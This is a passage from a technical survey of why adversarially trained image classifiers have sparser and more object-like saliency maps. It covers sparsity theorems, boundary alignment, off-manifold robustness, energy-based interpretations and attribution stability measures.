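Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked out what happens during training in a linear classifier. The label y is +1 or −1, the score is w · x, and the loss is g(−y w · x), where g is convex and never decreases. The logistic loss has this form. The worst l-infinity perturbation moves every feature by ε in the direction that hurts the true label, δᵢ = −yε sign(wᵢ), and the adversarial loss is

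g(ε‖w‖₁ − y w · x)

This holds for any budget. The l1 norm is inside g instead of being added to the loss, so the penalty has less effect on examples that the model classifies correctly by a wide margin.

To see what this does to individual weights, Chalasani and colleagues defined the strength of a feature as aᵢ = E[y xᵢ], after shifting the feature so that its averages in the two classes are aᵢ and −aᵢ. With a learning rate of 1, one step of gradient descent on an attacked example changes the weight by

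Δwᵢ = g′ · (y xᵢ − ε sign(wᵢ))

where g′ is the slope of g at that example. The slope is never negative and tends to be larger when the model is doing badly. Suppose that the feature is independent of the others once the label is known. Then a positive weight changes on average by at most the mean slope times (aᵢ − ε), and the bound becomes an equality as the weight approaches zero. For larger weights the average change is smaller, because the examples on which the feature points strongly to the right label also tend to have a lower slope.

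For example, two features might have strengths 0.5 and 0.05 and small positive weights, with a budget ε of zero in standard training and 0.1 in adversarial training. In standard training, the average updates are roughly proportional to +0.5 and +0.05, so both weights grow. In adversarial training, they are roughly proportional to 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4 and 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so the model keeps the strong feature and the weak one's weight shrinks towards zero. A weight with the wrong sign also shrinks faster in adversarial training. For a feature of strength −0.05 with a positive weight, the bound is −0.15, compared with −0.05 in standard training.

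The same rule explains why the weak features lost all their weight in Tsipras and colleagues' example. The strong feature has strength 0.9 and each weak one has strength 0.04, so with a budget of 0.08, the updates for positive weights near zero are proportional to +0.82 for the strong feature and −0.04 for each weak one.

Chalasani and colleagues' theorem describes only the average effect of one training step, not the final weights. It extends to groups of features if each group is independent of all other features given the label, but it then describes only a weighted average over the group. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related even among images of the same class, so a suitable group might have to include most of the image.

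In a one-layer model, sparse weights lead directly to sparse attributions. If the output is F(x) = A(w · x) for some smooth function A, Integrated Gradients with baseline u has a closed form:

IGᵢ(x, u) = [F(x) − F(u)] × wᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ) / (w · (x − u))

Each feature is attributed the same share of the change in output as it contributes to the change in score, so a feature with zero weight has zero attribution. Chalasani and colleagues also used this formula to connect adversarial training with stable attributions.

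### Gini scores and the comparison with l1 regularisation

Chalasani and colleagues then measured sparsity in trained models, including deep ones that their theorem doesn't cover. They used the Gini index of the absolute attributions. For d values sorted from smallest to largest, v₍₁₎ to v₍d₎, it is

G = 1 − 2 Σ (v₍ₖ₎ / ‖v‖₁) × (d − k + 0.5)/d

The Gini index of the values 0, 0, 0 and 1 is 0.75, and in general a single nonzero value among d gives 1 − 1/d. Multiplying all the values by a positive constant doesn't change the index, which is important because adversarial training makes gradients smaller as well as sparser.

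The experiments used convolutional networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, and logistic regression models trained on two tables, one describing edible and inedible mushrooms and the other describing spam and non-spam emails. For comparison, they also included models trained on unmodified data with l1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute values of the weights. The attribution methods were Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, which passes the difference between the output and a baseline output back through the network to the inputs.

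The table gives the average increase in the Gini index over a standard model, with the loss of accuracy on unmodified test data in brackets.

| Dataset and l-infinity budget | Attribution method | Adversarial training | l1 regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Integrated Gradients | 0.06 (0.8%) | 0.004 (0.4%) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | DeepSHAP | 0.06 (0.8%) | 0.007 (0.4%) |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Integrated Gradients | 0.06 (4.7%) | 0.008 (3.4%) |
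| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | DeepSHAP | 0.08 (4.7%) | 0.003 (3.4%) |
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | Integrated Gradients | 0.081 (0.57%) | 0.022 (1.51%) |
| Mushrooms, 0.1 | Integrated Gradients | 0.06 (2.5%) | 0.06 (2.6%) |
| Spam, 0.1 | Integrated Gradients | 0.17 (0.9%) | 0.15 (0.1%) |

The increases for images look small partly because some of the standard maps were already sparse. For example, most of an MNIST image is black, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels no attribution. The CIFAR-10 result is the most striking, since a budget of only 1/255 produced a clear increase while reducing accuracy only slightly.

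In logistic regression, l1 regularisation makes attributions almost as sparse as adversarial training does, as the theory predicts, because the weights and the gradient have the same pattern. In the deep networks, it is much less effective. The l1-regularised and adversarially trained models don't have exactly equal accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarially trained model has sparser attributions and is more accurate. Chalasani and colleagues concluded that sparse attributions in deep networks don't necessarily come from sparse weights.

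Setting many of a network's weights to zero doesn't necessarily make its saliency maps sparse, likely because the gradient at each pixel sums contributions from every path between that pixel and the output. Even with many weights at zero, nearly every pixel can still have a path. A convolutional network also applies the same few weights at every position in the image, so removing one doesn't zero the gradient at any particular pixel. Adversarial training instead acts on the input gradient itself, whatever combination of weights produces it.

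### A theorem for networks with a hidden layer

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the theory from linear models to networks with one hidden layer. Their network has a single output f(x) and two classes, labelled 0 and 1. For n training examples, they minimise

R(f) + ε TV(f) + λW(θ)

R is the average loss on unmodified examples. W is weight decay, half the sum of the squared weights. TV, the total variation, measures how far an attack can move the output in the wrong direction. For each example, this distance is the largest increase in f within the budget if the class is 0, or the largest decrease if the class is 1. TV is the average of these distances over the training set, divided by ε.

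When the perturbation budget ε is tiny, the largest change in f near x is about ε‖∇f(x)‖⋆, so TV approaches the average dual norm of the gradient. This is the earlier penalty applied to the gradient of the output instead of the loss, which makes it closer to the saliency maps people usually plot.

Theorem 1 describes what happens as the number of examples n and the number of hidden neurons m grow while ε and λ shrink to zero. The budget must not shrink too fast: both (log n)^(3/2)/(ε√n) and 1/(ε√m) have to go to zero. The ratio λ/ε must approach some positive, finite number α. For instance, m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3) satisfy these conditions. Then, with probability one, some subsequence of the trained networks converges to a function f that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such functions, minimises

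E‖∇f(x)‖⋆ + α[f]

The Barron semi-norm [f] is the smallest amount of weight decay with which a two-layer network of unlimited width can represent f. For an l-infinity attack, the first term is the average l1 norm of the gradient. Among classifiers that are equally good on the data, adversarial training therefore picks one with a small l1 gradient norm and low complexity.

Lunk and colleagues illustrated this with points in a square. In the inner part of the square both labels are equally likely, so the data don't determine where the boundary between the classes should run. Standard training gave a jagged boundary there. Their objective and ordinary adversarial training, both with an l-infinity budget, gave boundaries made largely of horizontal and vertical pieces. The gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so on those pieces only one of its two entries is far from zero. With an l2 budget,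 the boundary was smoother than in standard training but ran roughly diagonally, so both entries were far from zero.

The average l1 norm of the gradient over many images can also be small for a less useful reason, which is that the gradient is close to zero at most images and large at a few near the decision boundary. Saliency maps rescaled for display hide this, because rescaling removes differences in the gradient's overall size between images.

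### Tests on deep networks, and the difference between l-infinity and l2 training

Lunk and colleagues tested the prediction on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds, and on publicly available ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. As the l-infinity training budget rose, the average l1 norm of the gradient on test images fell, and the share of gradient entries below a fixed threshold rose. Networks trained with small budgets were about as accurate as standard ones but had sparser gradients. Very few entries were exactly zero, so "sparse" here means most entries are close to zero.

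The share of entries below a threshold is a weak measure of sparsity, because halving the whole gradient raises it without changing the map. They therefore also reported Hoyer sparsity, (√d − ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂)/(√d − 1), which is 0 when all entries have equal magnitude and 1 when only one is nonzero. Like the Gini index, it ignores overall size. Hoyer sparsity also rose with the l-infinity budget on both datasets. When they trained ResNet-18 networks against l2 attacks instead, it barely changed, falling slightly as the budget grew. More weight decay in standard training also had little effect on it. This is the most direct evidence that the sparsity in deep networks comes from the l-infinity budget and not from adversarial training in general.

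Lunk and colleagues also trained two-layer networks, the kind their theorem covers, to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. The Hoyer sparsity of the gradients was about 0.12 after standard training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with their own objective. A vector of independent Gaussian noise of the same length scores about 0.21. By this measure, the robust gradients are sparser than the standard ones, but only about as sparse as noise.

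An earlier result from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues seems to contradict the idea that l-infinity attacks have a special role. They plotted the average l1 norm of the gradient against its average l2 norm for many CIFAR-10 networks, and the points lay almost on a straight line, whatever the training method. Penalising either norm reduced both. Hoyer sparsity depends only on the ratio of these norms and the number of entries, so a constant ratio would mean that l-infinity training makes gradients smaller but not sparser.

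The two findings may be compatible. For images of CIFAR-10 size, Hoyer sparsity rises from 0.12 to 0.20 when the ratio of the norms falls by only about 9%. That drop would be hard to see in such a plot, especially for robust networks, which lie close to the origin because their gradients are small. The averages also depend most on the images with the largest gradients, whereas Hoyer sparsity gives each image equal weight. Lunk and colleagues' measure is better suited to detecting a change in sparsity, but the older result suggests that the change may be modest in some networks.

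### Can a theory of tiny budgets explain the effect of large ones?

Theorem 1 concerns a budget that shrinks to zero, but the measured sparsity keeps rising as the budget grows. If the penalty only breaks ties, sparsity should jump between no attack and a tiny one, then change little. The small-budget networks are consistent with this, since their saliency maps are sparser with almost no loss of accuracy. At larger budgets the networks also lose accuracy on unmodified images, so the penalty is no longer just breaking ties but trading accuracy for smaller gradients.

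Another difficulty is that only one function has the lowest expected loss when the loss is cross-entropy, which the theorem allows and the experiments use. This is because cross-entropy is strictly convex in the output and the theorem assumes that examples can occur anywhere in the input space. In the limit, the penalty therefore has no effect on which function is selected, and the limiting function is the same for l-infinity and l2 attacks. With an absolute-error loss, several functions can have the lowest expected loss, but they can differ only in regions where both classes are equally likely, as in the inner part of the square.

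Real training sets are finite, and a large network can fit one in many ways, so ties are much more common in practice than in the limit. Ribeiro and colleagues' results for linear regression are a better guide here because they cover every budget. When there are more variables than examples, many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly. For every l-infinity budget up to a certain threshold, adversarial training selects the perfect fit with the smallest l1 norm. Above the threshold, it starts to trade accuracy for smaller coefficients, much as the Lasso does. Once the budget reaches ‖Xᵀy‖∞/‖y‖₁, where X holds the inputs and y the targets, setting every coefficient to zero is optimal. Similarly, some small networks in Mądry and colleagues' experiments ended up predicting one class for every image. Sparsity can therefore rise with the budget over a wide range, but eventually the model ignores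 its input and a saliency map has nothing to explain.

The theorem also differs from practice in several other ways:

- It covers networks with one hidden layer, whereas the ResNets in the experiments have many. Lunk and colleagues expect an extension to deep residual networks to be possible but haven't proved one.
- Weight decay has to shrink at the same rate as the budget. In the CIFAR-10 experiments it stayed fixed while the budget changed, so larger budgets also gave the gradient penalty more influence relative to weight decay. That might account for part of the rise in sparsity.
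- The objective equals Mądry and colleagues' only for particular losses, such as absolute error. With cross-entropy it is a variant, although the two gave similar robustness and sparsity in the two-layer networks.

It is also unclear whether the penalty carries over to new images. Adversarial training restrains the gradient at the training images, but people usually want explanations for other images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, as training went on, gradient norms fell on the training images and rose on the test images. Lunk and colleagues measured sparsity on test images, so at least some of the effect carries over.

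Even a complete theory of sparsity would not explain why the maps resemble the objects in the images. An l1 penalty applies at the same rate to every pixel, regardless of its position. In the linear theory, the pixels that keep their weight are those most strongly related to the label across the whole dataset, which may not be the pixels of the object in a particular photograph. The resemblance also doesn't seem to depend on extra sparsity, since the robust classifier that Santurkar and colleagues used to generate recognisable images was trained with an l2 budget.

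## Why do the gradients come to resemble the object in the image?

The leading explanation is that a classifier has to respond to realistic changes in an image, such as a different ear shape, but gains much less from responding to unrealistic ones, such as faint static. Robust training penalises both responses, but the response to static shrinks first, so the gradient that remains looks more like part of an image. Experiments fit this explanation, but it is still a hypothesis for deep networks. The explanation grew out of two earlier ideas about the distance to the decision boundary and the boundary's tilt.

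### Alignment and the distance to the decision boundary

For a linear classifier, robustness and resemblance to the input can be the same number. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured robustness as the l2 distance from an image x to the nearest input that the model puts in another class. They measured resemblance by the alignment

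α(x) = |x · g| / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the predicted class's score and ‖·‖ is the l2 norm. The alignment equals the length of x times the absolute cosine of the angle between x and g, so it is largest when the gradient is a scaled copy of the image.

Suppose a classifier predicts the sign of w · x. Its gradient is w, and its decision boundary is the set of points where w · x = 0. The distance from x to that boundary is |w · x| / ‖w‖, which is the alignment. For example, if x = (3, 4), which has length 5, then weights of (1, 0) give a distance and alignment of 3/1 = 3, and weights of (3, 4) give 25/5 = 5. No weights give a larger distance, because the boundary passes through the origin, which is 5 away from x. The most robust classifier at x therefore has a gradient that points the same way as x.

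This equality no longer holds if the score includes a constant term. If the score is w · x + 2 with weights (1, 0), the distance from (3, 4) to the boundary rises to 5, but the alignment is still 3. For any constant b, the distance is at most α(x) + |b| / ‖w‖.

Many deep networks use ReLU activations, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear within each small region of input space, and Etmann and colleagues showed that each of its logits splits into two parts:

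z(x) = x · ∇ₓz(x) + Σ bₖ ∂z/∂bₖ

The bₖ are the bias terms, constants that the network adds inside its layers. For example, the single unit z = max(0, 2x − 1) has the value 5 at x = 3. The first part is 3 × 2 = 6 and the second is −1 × 1 = −1.

With several classes, the boundary depends on the difference between the predicted class's logit and its closest rival's. Etmann and colleagues proved that a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is at most the alignment plus two error terms. One error comes from the bias terms, and the other from the angle between the gradient of the predicted class's logit and the gradient of the logit difference. If both errors are small, a very robust model must have high alignment, but if they are large, the bound allows almost any alignment.

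Etmann and colleagues trained their networks with double backpropagation, which adds the squared l2 norm of the loss gradient to the loss, and used PGD only as one of three attacks for measuring robustness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' results suggest that double backpropagation is similar to adversarial training when the budget is small. Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a range of penalty strengths. On both datasets, the models with higher median robustness generally had higher median alignment.

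On MNIST, the alignment levelled off once the median distance to the boundary reached about 2.4. Up to that point, nearly all of the score difference came from the part that is linear in the image, but that part's share then fell abruptly below half. On ImageNet, the linear part became more important as robustness increased, so the models came closer to the simple linear case.

The relationship is much weaker for individual images. On MNIST, images further from the boundary had clearly higher alignment, but on ImageNet the two had no visible correlation in any of the models. The signed value of x · g / ‖g‖ was centred near zero on ImageNet, so the gradient was about as likely to match the photograph's negative as the photograph itself. The median alignment rose because these values became more spread out. The theory therefore can't predict which photographs will have clear saliency maps.

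It also requires very little resemblance in large images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values around 0.5 has a length of about 194. In the linear case without a constant term, a distance of 3 to the boundary corresponds to a cosine of only 0.015, or an angle of about 89 degrees. That is roughly six times the typical cosine for a random direction, but the gradient is still far from a copy of the image, so something else must explain why people can recognise the object in it.

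Etmann and colleagues warned against equating alignment with interpretability. Black pixels have the value 0 and add nothing to x · g, even if the model uses an empty area as evidence, as it might when telling a 3 from an 8. Alignment also depends on how the images encode colour and brightness. It compares the gradient with the whole image, so matching the background counts as much as matching the object.

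### Gradients that stay near realistic images

Most possible arrays of pixel values look like static, and only a tiny subset look like realistic images. Researchers often picture this subset as a manifold, a smooth, curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) proposes that adversarial training keeps the loss gradient close to this manifold. An attack adds a multiple of the gradient to an image, so if the attacked image still looks realistic, the gradient should contain recognisable features.

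To test whether attacks on robust networks stay closer to the manifold of realistic images, one study trained a VAE-GAN, a generative model that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. The rebuilt image approximates a nearby realistic one, so its distance from the attacked image measures how far the attack has moved off the manifold. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacks on robust networks stayed closer to the manifold than attacks on standard ones, and closer still when the network had trained against stronger attacks.

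These test attacks had an l2 budget of 12, compared with at most 4 in training, or 1.6 for CIFAR-10. They took 40 gradient steps, so the result is more relevant to generated pictures than to saliency maps. Models like the VAE-GAN tend to reconstruct smooth patterns better than noise, so smoother perturbations may explain part of the difference.

Kim and colleagues offered a conjecture based on an older idea called boundary tilting. Realistic images hardly vary in some directions. A standard model can use tiny differences in those directions to separate the classes, which tilts its decision boundary so that it passes close to the data. The loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so it points away from realistic images. Adversarial training would remove the tilt, because small perturbations can cross a boundary that close to the data.

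Kim and colleagues checked the idea on two elongated clouds of points in a plane. A small network with standard training learned a tilted boundary, and attacks on it moved points outside both clouds. Networks adversarially trained with l2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5 learned progressively less tilted boundaries, and attacks on them moved points towards the other cloud. The earlier example of a linear classifier for two normal distributions behaves in the same way. It is harder to check whether the same happens in a deep network with thousands of inputs, and Kim and colleagues left that for later work.

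A gradient can look realistic and still describe the model badly. Kim and colleagues cited Guided Backpropagation, an attribution method that produces sharp maps by partly recovering the input image, whatever the model decides. They therefore ran two further tests on CIFAR-10. In Remove and Retrain (ROAR), they set the pixels with the highest attributions to a constant value, trained new networks on the altered images and measured how far accuracy fell. In Keep and Retrain (KAR), they did the same with the pixels that had the lowest attributions. If an attribution method is good, accuracy should fall a lot in ROAR and only a little in KAR. They replaced between 10% and 90% of the pixels and compared the results with those for a random ranking.

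Stronger attacks in training generally led to better scores on both tests, for the loss gradient alone and for the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, which scored better overall. The one exception was the loss gradient alone for l2-trained networks in KAR. But the networks with better scores were less accurate on unmodified images.

Networks trained against l2 attacks were slightly better at identifying important pixels, while those trained against l-infinity attacks were much better at identifying unimportant ones. This fits their gradients, which looked smooth after l2 training and sparse but broken up after l-infinity training.

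Kim and colleagues concluded that adversarial training makes gradients better reflect the model's internal representation. Their tests don't quite establish this, because both train new networks. The tests measure how much information about the label the chosen pixels contain, which may differ from how much the original model used. A map that outlined the object would probably score well even if the original model relied on only a small part of the object.

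### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues made the link between gradients and the manifold precise. The manifold's tangent space at an image x is the flat surface that best approximates the manifold near x. Any small change u to the image is the sum of a part within the tangent space, which keeps the image realistic to first order, and a perpendicular part, u_off, which doesn't. The gradient g of a class score f splits in the same way into g_on and g_off.

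A model is off-manifold robust if unrealistic noise accounts for only a small share of its total sensitivity to noise:

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

Its gradient is on-manifold if the perpendicular part accounts for only a small share of the gradient's squared length:

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

Srinivas and colleagues proved that these two ratios are equal for very small Gaussian noise. To first order, the change in the score is g · u. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, (g · u)² averages σ²‖g‖². For the unrealistic part of the noise, only the perpendicular part of the gradient contributes, so the average is σ²‖g_off‖². Dividing one average by the other cancels σ² and leaves the second ratio.

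Suppose realistic changes are horizontal and the gradient is (3, 1). If the noise has variance σ² in each direction, the average squared change in the score is 10σ² for all the noise and σ² for its vertical part, a ratio of 0.1. The vertical component's share of the gradient's squared length is also 0.1. With larger noise, the curvature of the manifold also matters, and the two ratios may differ.

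The theorem nearly restates the problem, but it is useful because it turns a question about how gradients look into one about how models behave, namely why robust models should be less sensitive to unrealistic changes than to realistic ones.

### The signal and distractor parts of an image

A gradient that stays on the manifold may still highlight the background instead of the object, since changing the background can also produce a realistic image. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divided each image into a signal and a distractor. The signal is the smallest set of pixels for which the remaining pixels, the distractor, are statistically independent of the class. If cats and dogs appear against the same range of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor.

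They then considered the Bayes-optimal classifier, which is the best possible classifier for someone who knows exactly how likely every image is in each class. The gradient of its log-probability for class y is

∇log p(y | x) = ∇log p(x | y) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j)

where j runs over all the classes. Each gradient on the right points towards more typical images of one class, so it lies in the tangent space, and so does any combination of them. In the distractor pixels, these gradients are the same for every class. If d is their common value, the result there is d − Σⱼ p(j | x)d, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. The ideal classifier's gradient is therefore zero on the background and nonzero only on the signal.

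The signal is whatever predicts the class in the data, which may not be the object. If blue sky is more common in pictures of horses than of zebras, the sky is part of the signal, and even the ideal classifier's gradient would highlight it. Srinivas and colleagues also point out that some datasets have no distractor. When there are many varied classes, almost any background gives some hint about the class, so the ideal gradient might cover the entire image.

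### Why robust training might favour realistic directions

It isn't obvious that robust training should bring a network closer to this ideal, because the usual penalties and attack budgets make no distinction between realistic and unrealistic changes. Srinivas and colleagues' main argument is that the classification loss does. A penalty on the squared l2 norm of the gradient splits into two parts:

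λ‖g‖² = λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖²

The training images lie on the manifold, and the model has to respond to the differences between them to classify them correctly. Shrinking g_on therefore increases the classification loss, but shrinking g_off does not, so g_off should fall first as the penalty increases.

When a linear model is trained with squared error and weight decay, its weights are a weighted sum of the training inputs. If those inputs all lie in a flat subspace, the weights do too, so changing an input in a direction perpendicular to the subspace has no effect on the score.

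The argument doesn't carry over directly to l-infinity training, because that penalises the l1 norm, which doesn't split into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. Suppose all the data lie along the direction (2, 1) and a linear model must give the point (2, 1) a score of 1. The weights (0.4, 0.2) and (0.5, 0) both do this, but the first pair points along the data and the second points partly away from it. The first has the smaller l2 norm (0.447 against 0.5), while the second has the smaller l1 norm (0.5 against 0.6). The l1 penalty that makes gradients sparse can therefore also pull them off the manifold. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, though, attacks stayed closer to the manifold after l-infinity training than after standard training, so this effect was evidently not decisive there.

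### Three regimes of robustness

To test the idea, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, with random noise, or with l2 PGD, each at many strengths. They estimated the 128-dimensional tangent space at each image using an autoencoder that compresses images into 128 numbers. They then perturbed test images by a fixed distance, either within the tangent space or perpendicular to it, and measured how much each model's outputs changed.

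They also needed a measure of how realistic a gradient looks. Since nobody has the ideal classifier, they used the score of the data distribution (not to be confused with a classifier's class score), ∇log p(x | y), which points towards more probable images of a class. A diffusion model can estimate it as (D(x, σ) − x)/σ², where D(x, σ) is the model's denoised version of x at noise level σ. They compared this estimate with the classifier's gradient using LPIPS, which measures how similar two images are by comparing the activations they produce in another network, and which agrees well with human judgements.

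All three training methods produced the same sequence of regimes as the strength increased.

| Regime | Sensitivity to unrealistic changes | Sensitivity to realistic changes | Accuracy | Gradient's similarity to the diffusion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High, but falling | Roughly constant | High | Low, but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Roughly constant | Still high | Highest |
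| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falls steeply | Falling |

The similarity falls at the end, once the model stops responding to realistic changes, as the argument about the classification loss would suggest. This fall is evidence that robustness itself doesn't make gradients look like images, because if it did, more robustness should always help. PGD-trained models for a 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet showed the same rise and fall. For full-size ImageNet, Srinivas and colleagues tested only existing models, which weren't robust enough to reach the third regime, and the similarity rose without falling.

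However, the sensitivity results are only limited evidence that the gradient lies mostly on the manifold, because a model can be more sensitive to realistic changes than to unrealistic ones even when most of its gradient is off the manifold. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so there are 2,944 unrealistic directions and 128 realistic ones. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, the model would be equally sensitive, on average, to realistic and unrealistic perturbations of the same size, but about 96% of the gradient's squared length would be off the manifold. For half of the squared length to be on the manifold, the model's average squared response to realistic perturbations would have to be 23 times as large as its average squared response to unrealistic ones.

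The diffusion score is also an imperfect substitute for the ideal classifier's gradient. Following the score makes the whole image more probable, including the background, whereas the ideal gradient is zero on any distractor. High similarity between a model's gradient and the score suggests that the model's gradient looks like part of an image, but not that it picks out the object.

Srinivas and colleagues tested the distinction between signal and distractor directly in a smaller experiment. They placed the letter A above or below each MNIST digit, a design inspired by BlockMNIST, and added noise to either the letter or the digit. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. The task is easy, though, because the distractor is always the same letter and never overlaps the digit.

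Two steps of the explanation remain hypotheses, as Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge. One is that people find a gradient recognisable exactly when it lies on the signal manifold. The other is that robust training makes real networks less sensitive to changes off that manifold than to changes on it. The proofs cover very small noise and the ideal classifier, but they don't show that adversarial training brings a deep network closer to that classifier. The argument from the penalty assumes that the network can adjust g_on and g_off separately, which may not be possible when the same weights affect both.

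The theory also doesn't predict which features should stand out, though edges seem to matter. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports a correlation of about +0.56 between saliency maps and image edges for robust models, compared with about −0.45 for a standard model, even though both kinds of map highlight the same object. The manifold may explain why. Moving an object slightly is a realistic change that alters pixels mainly along the object's edges, so a gradient limited to realistic changes might be concentrated there.

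### Classifiers as energy-based models

Another line of work explains the resemblance by treating the classifier as a model of the images themselves. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed that the logits of an ordinary classifier also define a probability for every pair of image and label:

p(x, y) = exp(z(y)) / Z

where z(y) is the logit of class y and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The energy is E(x, y) = −z(y), so low energy means high probability. Because Z doesn't depend on the image, the gradient of the logit equals the gradient of log p(x, y). If these probabilities matched the real distribution of images, the gradient would point towards more typical examples of the class, and a saliency map would naturally contain the object's features.

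Standard training does not guarantee this resemblance. Cross-entropy equals E(x, y) − E(x), where E(x, y) = −z(y) is the energy of the image with its label and E(x) = −log Σ exp(z(k)) is its energy without a label. Adding the same function of x to every logit changes both energies by the same amount, so the loss and the predictions stay the same, but the gradient of each logit can change completely. This is one reason a standard model's gradients can be partly arbitrary.

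Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, argued that adversarial training improves the match near real images. During training, the attacks found nearby points where the energy for the true label was high, and the weight updates then lowered it. This left the energy low and fairly flat around real images. In the standard model they plotted, the low-energy region lay away from the real image, so following the gradient led away from realistic images.

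Random noise should have a similar but weaker effect, because it also reaches high-energy points, but less efficiently. To test this, Zhu and colleagues trained otherwise ordinary classifiers on noisy images. The classifier trained with the strongest noise could generate recognisable cars, birds and ships, while the one trained with a third as much noise produced almost nothing recognisable.

They also found that E(x) fluctuated during adversarial training without clear improvement, and that leaving it out when generating images gave better pictures. A new training method, which optimises the energies directly, raised the Inception Score on CIFAR-10 from 7.50 to 8.80. Yin, Zhang and colleagues have since used adversarial training to build models that both classify and generate images (*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*).

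All of this evidence comes from generated pictures, and even there researchers disagree about how attacks affect the energy. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) describes adversarial examples as high-energy points that adversarial training pulls back towards the unmodified images. But in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) found that attacks without a target class lower an image's energy, while targeted attacks raise it. The disagreement may partly come from confusing two energies, since an attack can increase the loss either by raising E(x, y) or by lowering E(x). In a follow-up, *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (2025), they found that more robust models often have a smoother energy landscape, meaning that attacks change an image's energy less.

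A recent experiment on saliency maps found an intermediate peak like the one in Srinivas and colleagues' results. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained 11 networks of the same design with different mixtures of label prediction and image modelling. They compared the networks' attribution maps with maps of where people had clicked to mark the regions that helped them recognise an object. The maps agreed best when image modelling had a weight of 0.3, and agreed less for both a pure classifier and a pure image model. The experiment didn't use adversarial training, so it doesn't test the three regimes, but it does suggest that learning to model images improves a network's maps only while the network still separates the classes well.

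### Inputs far from real images

Even the most robust networks confidently classify many inputs that look nothing like real images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* estimates the dimension of the set of inputs that a CIFAR-10 network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. This dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the inputs vary substantially. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard network and about 250 for the most robust ones, but only about 10 for real images of a class.

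The researchers sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced no recognisable pictures, while one with 71% produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, which came from the classes with the lowest dimensions. For most classes, the samples looked like noise even in the more robust networks.

These searches begin far from any photograph, whereas a saliency map uses the gradient at the photograph itself, which is similar to the inputs the network was robustly trained on. A robust network's gradient can therefore resemble the object at real images but be meaningless elsewhere. This matters for attribution methods that evaluate gradients away from the original image, such as Integrated Gradients with a black baseline.

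## Are the attributions more stable?

Adversarial training usually makes attributions more stable when someone adds random noise to an image or deliberately alters it to change the explanation. But *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) found the opposite when it measured the change in the attribution map relative to the change in the model's output scores. The differences were small, and this measure may penalise robust models because their outputs change less.

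### Three tests of stability

The simplest test is to add random noise to an image and compare the saliency maps before and after, using only noisy copies that get the same prediction as the original. Bhusal and colleagues compare the maps by structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how well brightness, contrast and pattern match in each patch and equals 1 for identical maps.

Random noise rarely produces the worst case, so another test uses an attack. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that a tiny perturbation can change a saliency map substantially without changing the prediction. In an example from *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019), a standard model still classified a photograph of a windflower correctly after the attack, but only one of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels in its map stayed in the top 1,000.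 The top-k overlap, which is the share of pixels that stay in the top group, was therefore 0.1%. Kendall's rank correlation compares the whole ranking. It is 1 if every pair of pixels keeps its order and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

Noise and attacks both test input-side stability. For output-side stability, Bhusal and colleagues use relative output stability (ROS), which divides the change in the map by the change in the logits:

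ROS(x) = max over x′ of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max(‖z(x) − z(x′)‖, c)

Here φ is the saliency map, z is the vector of logits, and x′ is any nearby image with the same prediction. The division by φ(x) is pixel by pixel, and the small constant c prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a lower value means a more stable explanation.

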